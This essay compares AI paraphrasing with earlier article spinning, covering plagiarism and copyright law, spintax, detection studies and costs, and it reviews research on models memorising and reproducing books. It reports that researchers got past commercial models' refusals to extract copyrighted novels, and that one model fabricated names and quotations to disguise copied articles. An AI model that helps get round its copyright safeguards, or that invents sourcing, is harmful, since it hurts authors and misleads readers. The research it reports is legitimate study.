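# AI plagiarism and rewording of copyrighted text: is it a new harm or article spinning made cheaper?

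## What separates plagiarism from copyright infringement, and what would make a harm distinct?

AI rewording means using a language model to change a text's words while keeping its meaning. A language model is a computer system that learns from very large amounts of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Current models can fluently reword a news article, a book chapter or a research paper within seconds, and the user can publish the result under any name. Many writers and publishers regard this as a new way of taking their work. Sceptics answer that web spammers did much the same twenty years ago with article spinning, which uses software to make many versions of a text, mostly by swapping synonyms. They add that people have always spread ideas by putting them into their own words.

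Plagiarism and copyright infringement are different wrongs, though people on both sides of the debate often use the terms interchangeably. They have different rules and are enforced by different people, and rewording affects them differently.

### Two wrongs and four cases

Plagiarism is presenting another's words or ideas as one's own, without credit. No US statute forbids it in general. Authors Alliance (2020), a nonprofit that advises writers on copyright, explains that community norms govern it and that the usual penalties are professional or academic. In some settings those norms have official force. The US health department's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (HHS, 2024) requires institutions that take Public Health Service research money to deal with allegations of research misconduct, including plagiarism. The department's definition, reproduced in CustomsMobile's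 *Plagiarism*, covers taking another person's "ideas, processes, results, or words" without appropriate credit, but excludes stock phrases for common methods, self-plagiarism and authorship disputes. A researcher who rewords every sentence of a stolen paper can therefore still be guilty of plagiarism, because rewording doesn't change the paper's ideas, processes or results.

Copyright infringement is copying protected expression without permission or a legal defence, whether or not the copier gives credit. A statute prohibits it, and the copyright owner can sue.

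A single newspaper article is enough to show how the two come apart. Suppose a reporter publishes a long investigation into a hospital's billing.

If a health blogger posts a reporter's whole article with the reporter's name at the top and a link to the newspaper, it is not plagiarism, because nobody is misled about who wrote it. It is still very probably copyright infringement, because crediting the reporter does not give the blogger permission to copy the article. The University of Manitoba's *Copyright Infringement and Plagiarism* gives this advice under Canadian law, and Plagiarism Today's *The Biggest Difference Between Plagiarism And Copyright* makes the same point about attribution for American readers.

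A columnist reads the investigation, takes its explanation of why the hospital overcharges, and presents it as her own insight in entirely fresh sentences. She has plagiarised the reporter, and she has almost certainly infringed nothing, since copyright leaves ideas and facts free for anyone to use. (Old works give the same result for another reason. Auburn University's *Copyright vs. Plagiarism* has the example of someone who posts a Shakespeare sonnet under their own name: plagiarism, but the copyright ran out long ago.)

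A website that changes a few words in each sentence of a newspaper's investigation and publishes it under an invented byline commits both plagiarism and copyright infringement. A radio presenter who reports the findings in her own words and names the newspaper commits neither.

If the website keeps rewriting, the infringement claim weakens as the wording and structure move further from the original, and eventually it fails. The result is still plagiarism, because the reporter gets no credit. A machine that paraphrases well can therefore help someone avoid copyright infringement without making their use of the text any more honest.

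### What copyright protects

The rule behind the columnist's case is that copyright protects expression, the way someone says a thing, but not the facts or ideas expressed. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that an output "in the style of" an author does not necessarily infringe, because the law generally protects specific works rather than an author's style.

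Copyright protects expression beyond a text's exact words, so a paraphrase can infringe. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (pre-publication version, May 2025), the right to make copies extends to non-literal copies with significant variations, as long as they remain substantially similar to the original. A separate right covers adaptations such as translations and abridgements.

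A paraphrase restates the meaning of its source in different words. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives the example of "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do," which have no words in common. A sentence that short contains little to protect beyond the idea. But a rewriter could replace every word of a novel and still keep the author's scenes, their order and much of the detail, and a good deal of that may count as expression.

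Courts use the test of substantial similarity to decide whether a work takes enough protected expression from another to infringe. The owner must first prove actual copying, often by showing that the copier had access to the work. For a language model, evidence that the developer trained it on the work might suffice. The owner must then prove that the works are substantially similar. The Congressional Research Service calls this test difficult to define and collects differing formulas from the courts. One is whether the works have a similar "total concept and feel", and another is whether an ordinary reasonable person would fail to tell them apart. Judges weigh how much the copier took and how important that part was to the original.

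Even a substantially similar copy can be lawful if it is fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. The U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights* lists four factors for judges to consider:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copied work;
3. how much of the work the copier took, and how substantial that part was;
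4. the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

A defendant who claims fair use has to prove it. The House committee that reported on the 1976 Copyright Act thought no general definition was possible, so courts weigh the four factors on the facts of each case, without a fixed formula. The committee gave a news report that summarises an article with brief quotations as an example of what might be fair. The Supreme Court has called the fourth factor the most important, and it lets a publisher argue about lost readers or lost sales. Plagiarism has no real equivalent of this defence, and a use that is fair in law can still hide whose work it was.

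### Three routes from a source to a reworded text

A model can get hold of someone else's text in three ways, and they differ in who makes the choices.

The user can paste the source into the prompt and ask for a new version, even if the text was not in the model's training data. According to the Copyright Office, the amount of text a model can take at once has grown from 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) for GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, to one million and ten million for Meta's Llama 4 models, which is room for several long books at least. The user picks the source, orders the rewording and decides whether to credit anyone, while the AI company supplies the tool. Article spinning divided the work in the same way. According to Plagiarism Today's *Article Spinning*, the spammer did the whole job and the seller only provided the software. The same article contrasts this with generative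 AI, where the user usually sees only the output and has no control over the process. That contrast seems right for the other two routes but not for pasting.

Another way is retrieval, in which the system fetches documents for the model to use in answering a question. The Copyright Office describes two forms. In one, a developer copies material into a database in advance, as the researchers who introduced the method did with Wikipedia, which they split into chunks of 100 words. In the other, the system searches the web when the user asks a question. If a user asks which show won the award for outstanding drama at the 2024 Emmys, Anthropic's assistant Claude can write several search queries, send them to a search engine, retrieve the full text of articles from CBS, Billboard and others, and compose an answer from them. The user did not ask for a rewording or choose CBS as a source. The company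 running the system decided which sources the system may use, how closely the answer may follow them and whether it names them. If the user then hands in the answer as her own work, she may be plagiarising a reporter whose article she has never seen.

The last route is memorisation, in which a model's weights store passages from its training data. The weights are the numbers that determine what the model writes, and training adjusts them so that each next word of the training text becomes a little more probable. The model mostly learns general patterns of language this way, but sometimes it learns a specific passage. The Copyright Office cites a test on Meta's Llama 3 with Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20%, then gave each remaining word more than 90%. Given only the first word, it would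 therefore produce the whole sentence at least about one time in seven (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

Whether this amounts to a copy inside the model is disputed. Google told the Copyright Office that the model contains no copy of the training data. In the Office's view, when a model reproduces a training text that was not in the prompt, the text must exist in the weights in some form. Some critics object that researchers need carefully chosen prompts to get such passages out. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) has a good reply, which is that the need for a particular prompt shows only that the passage does not come out under every prompt, not that the prompt put it there.

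Responsibility is most divided on this route. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) distinguishes extraction, where a user deliberately gets the model to output an exact or near-exact copy, from regurgitation, where the model outputs one whatever the user intended. In both cases the developer chose the training data, but whoever deploys the model decides which filters to use, and that may be someone else. For example, the Copyright Office reports more than six million downloads in one month for a single version of Llama 3, whose weights Meta gives away. The user may not know that the output copies or loosely rewords an author's work.

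It can be hard to tell from the output alone whether a model memorised the source text, retrieved it, or was given it by a user. Publication dates help a little, because a model cannot have memorised an article that appeared after its training ended. A reworded version of this morning's news must therefore come from retrieval or from somebody pasting it in.

### Four senses of "distinct"

The claim that AI rewording is a distinct harm could mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

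A harm could be distinct because earlier methods did not cause it. An article spinner had to publish a copy for it to be of any use. A chatbot can reword an article privately, for one reader at a time, without leaving a public copy, and that might qualify as a new kind of harm.

Calling AI rewording a new harm could mean that an old injury now happens much more often. Showing this requires counts of the rewordings people made and used before and after AI tools arrived, not just evidence that a machine can produce a million of them. An increase can matter even if the injury is the same, since editors who can handle ten reworded manuscripts a month may not be able to handle a thousand.

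The harm could also be harder to detect or remedy. Plagiarism checkers usually use text-matching software, which looks for strings of words that a document shares with known documents, and Wahle's pair of sentences shares none. To remedy the harm, someone also has to identify the source and find a person or company to hold accountable.

A harm may also be distinct because different people suffer it or are responsible for it. If the losses move from bloggers to newspapers and novelists, or the blame moves from a spammer to one of the world's largest companies, the change matters for policy even if each rewording looks just like the old ones.

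All of these are comparisons, so they need a baseline. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed one for a different debate, about whether AI companies should release models whose weights anyone can download. Critics had listed harmful things that people could do with such models. Kapoor and colleagues asked how much the models add to what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already allow, and called that addition the marginal risk. An analyst first specifies the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without the new technology. The analyst then presents evidence of added risk, estimates how easily defenders could adapt, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

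Two examples from Kapoor and colleagues show why a precedent does not settle the matter. Hackers could use open models to search software for weaknesses, but they already had automated tools for that, and defenders can use the models too, so Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low. Faked sexual images of real people also had a long history, from Photoshop to a bot on the messaging service Telegram that produced over 100,000 of them. But they judged the marginal risk considerable, because people could now adapt a model to a particular victim, non-experts could use the result, and the software ran on an ordinary phone or laptop. Plausible defences therefore looked hard to implement.

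For rewording, the baseline is what spinning software, paraphrasing tools and paid human rewriters could already do, minus what plagiarism checkers, search engines, editors and copyright claims could already stop. Kapoor and colleagues' method fits this case imperfectly. They wrote about intentional misuse, which leaves out the user who receives a memorised passage without knowing it, and they say their method does not weigh risks against benefits. A small marginal harm can also add to a large existing one. If spinning was already bad for writers, AI rewording that is no worse than spinning can still be bad for them.

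Whether AI rewording seems like a new harm also depends on what it is compared with. A model that writes clean prose looks like a major advance over the synonym-swapping software of 2005. But a competent human rewriter could always produce clean prose in an afternoon for a fee, and compared with that, the model is mostly cheaper and faster.

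## How does rewording by a language model differ from article spinning?

The spinning software of 2005 produced prose so clumsy that hardly anyone would read it to the end. That was good enough for its users, who wanted search engines to find their pages. Someone who pastes an article into a language model today usually wants a version that readers will accept.

### Writing for search engines

In the early 2000s, Google and then its rivals ranked web pages partly by the links that other pages made to them. Brunton (2013), in *Spam*, a history of junk on the internet, describes how spammers responded by building networks of fake blogs that linked to one another and to the sites they wanted to promote. The blogs needed a constant supply of words, and RSS feeds, the format in which blogs and news sites send out new posts, supplied them for free. One fake blogger, "Terra", put out 160 entries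 in a month. Software had assembled them from anything that mentioned the name Tyler, so the film director Tyler Perry, the economist Tyler Cowen and the traffic engineers of the City of Tyler appear side by side. A human visitor could see at once that something was wrong, but blogs like Terra's were meant only for the programs that index the web.

Pages with the same content rarely ranked highly next to each other, so a marketer gained little by posting one article on hundreds of sites. Spinning offered a way round this. According to Plagiarism Today's *A Brief History of Article Spinning*, the first widely known spinner was Articlebot, which Don Harrold launched in 2004. The user pasted in an article and got back thousands of versions. Competitors soon drove the price down, from $100 a month for the full package in mid-2005 to $40 a month in late 2007, and to a single payment of $30 by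 the time Articlebot closed in 2010. Some rivals also pulled posts from blog feeds to reword, and bloggers began to find oddly reworded copies of their own writing. But the favourite source for people who spun articles was the article directory, where writers posted promotional articles for others to find and were less likely to object to their reuse.

*DSpin* (Zhang, Wang and Voelker, 2014) describes a typical spinning campaign. Marketing software picks an article from a directory, often on a subject unrelated to the site it will promote. It passes the article to a spinner, which makes many versions and checks them against Copyscape, a commercial plagiarism checker. The marketing software posts the versions that pass the check to hundreds of websites, each with a link to the promoted site, through intermediary computers that hide the sender. In one campaign, spun English articles on German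 and Japanese wikis linked to a page about cameras, which linked to adult webcam sites.

In February 2011 Google changed its ranking system in an update known as Panda, which affected 12% of search results. Google aimed it at content farms, sites that publish large volumes of cheap text to earn advertising money. Spun pages had the same weaknesses and also fell in the rankings. Plagiarism Today considers spinning dead as a marketing tactic from then on, but data from Zhang and colleagues suggest a slower decline. In December 2012 they collected pages from 797 wikis that spammers were using and classed 36% of the valid pages as spun. They had picked those wikis because of the spam, so the figure doesn't represent the web as a whole, but many people evidently still thought spinning was worthwhile nearly two years after Panda.

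By then free spinners were becoming available, and students had started using them under the name "paraphrasing tools." One student handed in an essay on George Orwell's *1984* in which "Big Brother is watching you" had become "Enormous Sibling is viewing you."

### How spintax works

The Best Spinner, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the leading program of its day, cost $77 a year. They bought a copy and reverse-engineered it. The program downloaded a fresh synonym dictionary every time it started. In August 2013 the dictionary held 750,114 synonyms for 92,386 words and phrases. The program looked up the words of an article in this dictionary and wrote the alternatives into the text in a notation called spintax, which encloses each set of choices in curly brackets and separates the choices with vertical bars. To make a new article, the program picked one choice from every set.

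Here is an invented sentence in spintax:

> The {hospital|clinic|infirmary} {charged|billed|invoiced} {patients|clients|sufferers} {twice|doubly|two times} for {routine|ordinary|everyday} {tests|exams|trials}, and {managers|bosses|directors} {knew|understood|realised} the {mistake|error|blunder} was {costly|expensive|pricey}.

The first set alone gives three possible sentences. Each additional set of three triples the number, so ten sets give 3¹⁰, or 59,049. One of these is the original sentence, and another is "The infirmary invoiced sufferers doubly for everyday trials, and bosses realised the blunder was pricey."

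Plagiarism Today estimates that a 500-word article in which 125 words have three synonyms each can produce over 300,000 combinations. The actual number is far higher, because 3¹²⁵ has 60 digits. But the number of combinations is a poor measure of how different the versions are. Each of the 59,049 sentences above differs from 20 others in only one set, and all of them make the same statement in the same order.

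The Best Spinner let users choose whether it tried to replace every word or one word in two, three or four. They could also tell it never to keep the original word. (In the example above, that leaves two choices in each set and cuts the total to 1,024.) The manual advised changing at least one word in four because, it said, checkers such as Copyscape looked for matching strings of four words or more. When Zhang and colleagues ran a 482-word article through the program at the one-in-four setting, with up to three synonyms per word, 84% of the words in the spun versions still came from the original. At the most aggressive settings the share fell to 35%, not far above the 26% that unrelated articles had in common. So spinners usually produced mostly the old article, with enough new words scattered through it to break up the matching strings.

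Users could also edit the spintax by hand. Writing good alternatives for every phrase could produce thousands of readable articles, but it took the labour that the software was meant to save.

### Tortured phrases

A synonym list is weak because two words can mean the same thing in one sentence but not in another. In Wahle's example, "financial institute" can replace "bank" when somebody deposits money there but not when somebody ties up a boat there. The problem is worst for technical terms, because a phrase such as "random forest" (a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees) has a meaning that its separate words don't have.

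Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) named the result in *Tortured phrases*. They kept finding strange versions of familiar terms in recent computer science papers: "arbitrary timberland" for "random forest", "flag to clamor" for "signal to noise", "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", and "underground creepy crawly state" for "ant colony". They searched the literature for 30 such phrases and found the most matching papers in an established journal, Elsevier's *Microprocessors and Microsystems*.

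A scientist who knew the field would be unlikely to invent such terms, so Cabanac and colleagues looked for software that would produce them. They reproduced the tortured terms by feeding the correct ones into Spinbot, a free online spinner. They also gave it "The road to hell is paved with good intentions" several times. One run returned the proverb unchanged, and another returned "The way to damnation is cleared with sincere goals." These tests show that ordinary spinning could produce the phrases, but they don't prove that Spinbot was used for any particular paper. Cabanac and colleagues left other rewriting tools and machine translation open as explanations.

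A logistics paper in the journal included a survey of earlier research that seemed to consist of mechanically reworded abstracts from other papers. An abstract about neural networks had used NLP for natural language processing and CNN for convolutional neural network. The reworded version expanded them as "Neuro-Linguistic Programming" and "Cable News Network". Another abstract had reported how accurately a program classified tweets from different industries. The reworded version changed "telecom" to "correspondence" but kept every percentage to the second decimal place, so anyone who compared the figures could still trace the text to its source.

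Some rewriters instead used back-translation, which means translating a text into another language and then back again. It needs no synonym dictionary and can change the order of a sentence, because the translation software writes each sentence anew. Cabanac and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 50 mathematics abstracts into Chinese and back. A program that detects text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scored none of the original abstracts above 90%, but it scored ten of the back-translated versions above that level. Translation software of that period already relied on language models, which may explain the higher scores. Back-translation therefore falls somewhere between article spinning and later rewording by language models. Commercial paraphrasing tools also moved beyond replacing individual words. Wordtune, which the Israeli company AI21 Labs released in 2020, suggests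 whole rephrased sentences as the user writes.

Tortured phrases still appear in the literature. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) describes a screening program that uses them to pick out suspect papers, which a person then checks.

### What a language model does instead

A language model rewords a passage without using a list of synonyms. The software splits the user's instruction and the passage into tokens, and the model represents each token as a long list of numbers. It then recalculates each token's numbers many times, using the tokens before it. As a result, "bank" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about a deposit than in one about a boat.

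The model then writes the answer one token at a time, predicting each from the instruction, the whole source passage and the answer so far. A spinner makes each choice independently of the others, so the number of possible versions multiplies quickly and "sufferers" can end up in the same sentence as "trials".

The following passage is invented, and so are both rewrites, which imitate typical output from the two methods.

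| Original | Spun | Reworded by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| St Anne's Hospital charged 412 patients twice for the same blood test last year. Staff warned the finance office in March, but managers did not correct the bills until a patient complained to the state regulator in November. The hospital has since repaid $61,800. | St Anne's Healing Center charged 412 sufferers twice for the equivalent blood test a year ago. Staff cautioned the fund office in Walk, yet supervisors did not address the charges until a patient grumbled to the state controller in November. The medical clinic has since reimbursed $61,800. | A billing error that staff at St Anne's Hospital reported in March went uncorrected for eight months, until one patient alerted the state regulator. The hospital had billed 412 people two times for a single blood test. It has now refunded $61,800. |

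Neither rewrite shares four consecutive words with the original, so a checker that looked only for matches of that length would flag neither. The spun version keeps the three sentences in order and replaces words one at a time, including the month. The other version opens with the delay, moves the double charge to the second sentence, and adds that eight months had passed, a figure calculated from the two dates.

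The fluent version also contains two changes that are easy to miss. It leaves out "last year", and it calls the double charge an "error", although the original doesn't indicate whether the hospital did it by accident. Unlike the spun version, it gives readers no sign that something has gone wrong with the text.

The same procedure lets a model shorten a passage, expand it, rewrite it for children or lawyers, or translate it into Spanish, because each of these means continuing from a source and an instruction. A model can also break the one-to-one match between source and copy by merging several sources into one paragraph or spreading one source over several paragraphs. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), which sets out the tasks for an annual text-analysis competition, includes both cases. A synonym list can't be used to do either, and although spammers sometimes stitched together pieces of different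 articles, the separate pieces were still recognisable.

The two tools also suit different users. Plagiarism Today points out that spinners were made for producing thousands of articles and were little use to anyone who needed just one. A student, a lawyer or an editor can use a single page from a language model. Spinners were sold by small developers on the fringes of the web, whereas Google, which fought spinners after years of dismissing the problem, now builds text generators of its own.

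### The 2022 test on human readers

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2022) made an early head-to-head comparison in *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*. They built a collection of about 200,000 examples from scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and student theses, and had two language models paraphrase the originals: OpenAI's GPT-3, in a version with 175 billion parameters, and Google's T5, with 11 billion.

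A bare instruction was not enough for the models of that time, so Wahle and colleagues included example pairs of originals and human paraphrases in the prompt. They limited the output to 90% of the original's length because people tend to shorten what they paraphrase. They also had each model write several candidates and kept the one that best combined similar meaning with different wording. These steps took some care, so a careless user would have got worse results from GPT-3 than the test shows.

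The tools used for comparison were SpinnerChief, a paid spinner that had been the hardest to detect in earlier work, and BERT and RoBERTa, two smaller language models that fill in blanks. Software deleted some of the words in a passage and the model guessed replacements that fitted the rest, so it worked like a spinner that took context into account.

Fifty people then read single paragraphs and said whether each was original or machine-paraphrased. They never saw a paraphrase next to its source. Another 55 people, all with university degrees or a record of research on plagiarism detection, rated paragraphs from 1 to 5 for clarity, fluency and coherence.

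| Text | Readers' accuracy | Clarity | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 3.98 | 4.21 | 3.81 |
| SpinnerChief | 82% | 2.52 | 2.94 | 2.83 |
| BERT | 67% | 3.45 | 3.34 | 3.73 |
| RoBERTa | 65% | – | – | – |
| T5 | 56% | – | – | – |
| GPT-3 | 53% | 3.92 | 3.60 | 3.72 |

Guessing would give 50%, so readers could usually spot the spinner's work and could barely do better than chance with GPT-3's. The quality ratings point the same way, with one exception. GPT-3 came close to the originals on clarity and coherence but was 0.6 points behind on fluency. (The paper's abstract credits GPT-3 with scores of 4.0, 4.2 and 3.8, but in the detailed results those are the scores of the original texts.)

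BERT chose words in context but still replaced them one by one, while GPT-3 could also rebuild the sentence. Accuracy fell 15 points from SpinnerChief to BERT and another 14 from BERT to GPT-3. These drops would show that choosing words in context and changing the structure each brought about half of the improvement only if SpinnerChief and BERT changed similar amounts of text, and the sources disagree about how much SpinnerChief changed. BERT replaced 15% of the words. Wahle and colleagues say in one place that SpinnerChief tried to change every fourth word and in another that it changed 50%, while *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (2021), an earlier paper from the same group, measured 12.58% at the default setting.

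GPT-3 also reused more of the source's wording than its scores suggest. In the paper's opening example, a passage about Bill Gates and Roger Federer playing a charity tennis match, GPT-3 rearranged the first sentence and then repeated the phrase "noncompetitive tennis match at a sold-out Key Arena in Seattle" exactly. Larger models preserved meaning better in these tests but often repeated the source's wording, so the researchers favored outputs that repeated less of it.

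These results are dated, since GPT-3 is from 2020. The test also measured only whether people could tell that a machine had reworded a paragraph, not whether they could identify whose paragraph it was.

### How newer models change wording and meaning

Later tests have mostly measured the texts themselves. For the plagiarism task in the 2025 competition, Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues took pairs of similar scientific papers and replaced paragraphs in one with paraphrased paragraphs from the other (*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, 2025). They paraphrased with versions of Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral, which anyone can download. The collection has 78,038 pairs.

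The wording of the prompt mattered a good deal. When Greiner-Petter and colleagues simply asked for a paraphrase for a professional audience, technical passages often changed too little, particularly if they contained formulas. So they wrote a second prompt that asked for new sentence structures and as little overlap as possible, and a third that supplied the preceding paragraph so that the new one would fit. Nearly all the detection systems in the competition found more of the paragraphs from the simple prompt. The choice of model mattered too. Mistral, the smallest of the three at 7 billion parameters, often added explanations, made up facts or repeated itself in a loop.

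A simple request removes more of the original wording when the text is an ordinary news article. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, asked three models, phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rewrite 200 articles in their own words, as a different newspaper would report them, while keeping every fact, name and number. They then measured what share of all the five-word strings in each rewrite and its source appeared in both. The median was 4% for phi4 and 6% for each of the other two models. It was 81% for reprints with light cuts of the kind newspapers make to agency copy. None of the three models was among the leading ones by late 2026, so rewording at this level no longer requires an expensive system.

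The rewrites put the original reporting into new sentences, keeping far more of its names and numbers than of its phrases. In the median phi4 rewrite, only 21% of the names, figures and quotations were absent from the original, and that overstates the change because shortened quotations counted as new. When different outlets reported the same event independently, the median was 68%.

Whether a language model keeps the exact meaning is less certain. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares essays that people revised after expert feedback with revisions of the same essays by OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, which was given the same feedback. The study represented each essay's content as numbers and measured how far each revision moved from the original. The human revisions moved a little in various directions, while the model's moved a long way, mostly in the same direction, even when it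 was told to make minimal edits. Revising an argument allows more change than paraphrasing one, and such measures can pick up style as well as meaning. Still, a model that makes large changes when told to make small ones can't be relied on to preserve an author's point.

Small changes in meaning are harder to catch. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) made single changes to the certainty, frequency or precision of scientific writing, such as turning "may cause" into "causes". Four AI models then judged whether the meaning had stayed the same. When the altered sentence was part of a broader rewrite, the models wrongly approved it 23 to 60 percentage points more often than when they saw the edit alone. A short checklist of the text's claims reduced wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points. Only three of the eight comparisons met all the quality criteria set in advance, but all eight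 showed effects in the same direction. Asking a second model whether a rewrite is accurate is therefore a weak safeguard unless the user also tells it what to look for.

### What a thousand articles cost

Judging by the old prices, cost was probably not an obstacle to article spinning, so AI rewording seems to be more than spinning made cheaper. Suppose somebody wants 1,000 reworded articles of 500 words each.

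| Method | Price | Cost of 1,000 articles | Price from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance rewriter | $2–$8 an hour (2014) | $2,000–$8,000, at one article an hour | Zhang and colleagues |
| Spinning service | $5 for 500 articles, including posting (2014) | $10 | Zhang and colleagues |
| The Best Spinner | $77 a year (2014) | $77, with no charge per article | Zhang and colleagues |
| Spinbot | $5 for 1,000 credits (2021) | $5, at one credit per article | Cabanac and colleagues |
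| Language model | $1 per million tokens in, $5 per million out (assumed) | about $4 | illustrative rate |

The estimated cost of using the model depends on the rate assumed for each token. Since 500 words come to roughly 670 tokens, the job needs about 0.7 million tokens of input and the same amount of output. At ten times the assumed rate, it would cost about $40. Someone with a suitable computer can avoid the fee by running a model locally, as Metales and colleagues did with compressed copies of phi4 and Llama 3.2. The freelance rate is old and comes from the bottom of the market, and a skilled writer would presumably charge much more.

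Even with generous allowances for all this, the big fall in price came with the spinner, which was already hundreds of times cheaper than a freelancer in 2014. A language model costs about as much as a spinner did, but it can paraphrase competently, which used to require a person. This matters a great deal to anyone who wants readers, although it makes little difference to a spammer who only needs to get past a search engine.

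A publisher saves less if it checks the articles for accuracy. If a person spends ten minutes comparing each rewrite with its source, checking a thousand articles takes 167 hours. At $8 an hour, that costs more than $1,300, compared with $4 for the model.

Someone also has to find any facts that are not in the source. When journalists rework an agency story or a press release, they usually add names and figures of their own. Metales and colleagues studied 63 pairs of articles in which two outlets had used the same source, and in the median pair 57% of the names, figures and quotations in the later article were new. A model can add details that look similar. When phi4 was told to add three or four plausible details so that its copy would read like independent reporting, it made up names, numbers, places and quotations.

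## How often do language models copy the text they were trained on?

Unlike an article spinner, which needs an article to reword, a language model can sometimes write out a memorised passage that the user has never seen. How often this happens depends greatly on whether the user is trying to extract the text. Researchers trying to recover a famous novel have got nearly all of it out of some models, but experts who searched millions of ordinary conversations found a few dozen memorised passages, mostly a sentence or two long.

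### How researchers measure memorisation

Researchers don't have to wait for a model to copy something. They can put the first half of a passage from a book in the prompt, read off the probability that the model gives to each token in the second half, and multiply these numbers, as with Chomsky's sentence about green ideas:

P(second half) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × p₅₀

The product falls quickly unless every token is close to certain. For simplicity, this table gives all 50 tokens the same probability.

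| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 in a row | Attempts needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | fewer than 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | about 200 |
| 0.87 | 0.001 | about 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.000000000000001 | about a quadrillion |

In real text the probabilities vary, and one unlikely token can sharply lower the probability of the whole passage. A passage of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a total probability of 61%. If one of those tokens has a probability of 0.01 instead, the total drops to 0.6%.

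Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, counted a passage as memorised if a model given its first half had at least a 0.1% chance of producing the second. The 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 1 had a 35% chance of completing one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, so a user who supplied the opening would need about three attempts to get the rest. Passages near 0.1% may be easier to get than that figure suggests, because later work by the same group found that they often come out almost word for word on the first try if the software picks tokens by a fixed rule instead of at random.

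Researchers usually treat 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the shortest match that can prove memorisation. Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that a short match may be a common phrase, or the prompt may already have contained the words. Each further word multiplies the ways the sentence could have continued, so a match soon becomes too long to put down to chance. The table's probability of 0.5 per token is probably high for prose that a model has never seen, and even at that rate 50 tokens in a row would practically never match.

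This minimum excludes shorter matches, such as one of 15 words, that may well come from memory, because nobody can be sure that they do. The test also counts only exact wording, so it can miss a passage with a few changed words. It therefore gives a conservative estimate of copying and can't measure rewording.

### Which books the models have memorised

Cooper and colleagues applied the method to 200 books and 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training. They tested a passage starting every ten characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

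Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. Given only the first few words of the first chapter, it produced nearly the whole Harry Potter book almost word for word. Earlier studies usually reported an average over randomly chosen passages, which can be low even if a model has memorised a few books in full.

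Repetition probably explains much of the difference between books. In its defense against a lawsuit by novelists, OpenAI (2026) says that an often-quoted passage may appear hundreds of times in a model's training data, so the model learns it as though it were a common idiom. Developers try to remove duplicates from their training data for this reason. But quotations alone can hardly account for an entire novel, and Meta did train Llama 3.1 70B on Books3.

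Commercial chatbots have safeguards that a downloaded model may lack, such as training to refuse requests for copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They measured how much of the first Harry Potter book each model produced in one run, counting only long stretches that matched the original almost exactly.

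| Model | Developer | Share of the book |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 4.0% |

Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and their figures come from runs where the researchers had overcome the refusals. Even then, GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter. The table isn't a ranking, because the settings differed from model to model.

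Harry Potter is also an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of their experiments recovered 10% of the text or less. Claude produced almost all the text of two of these books and of two older books that are out of copyright. The researchers had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, so a typical book would presumably yield less. All four models are now old, and Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat service by the end of November 2025. But the procedure still worked on some of the systems when the researchers checked again that December.

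### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books after extra training on novels. They tested 81 books by 47 authors, giving each model summaries of short excerpts and having it write 100 versions of each excerpt. Models given extra training only on Haruki Murakami's novels also reproduced text by more than 30 other authors. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models must have stored that text before the extra training.

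The percentage depends on what counts as a match. Liu and colleagues counted a word of the book as "covered" if it was part of a run of five or more words that also appeared in any output.

Cooper, who worked on both of the earlier book studies, considers this measurement invalid. One of Cooper's objections is that five words, far fewer than 37, can match by chance. A model might write "two cups on the table", Cooper's invented example, in any kitchen scene. The models also generated about 100 times as much text as each book contains, so they had many chances to produce such phrases. For 24 of the 243 book-model pairs, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

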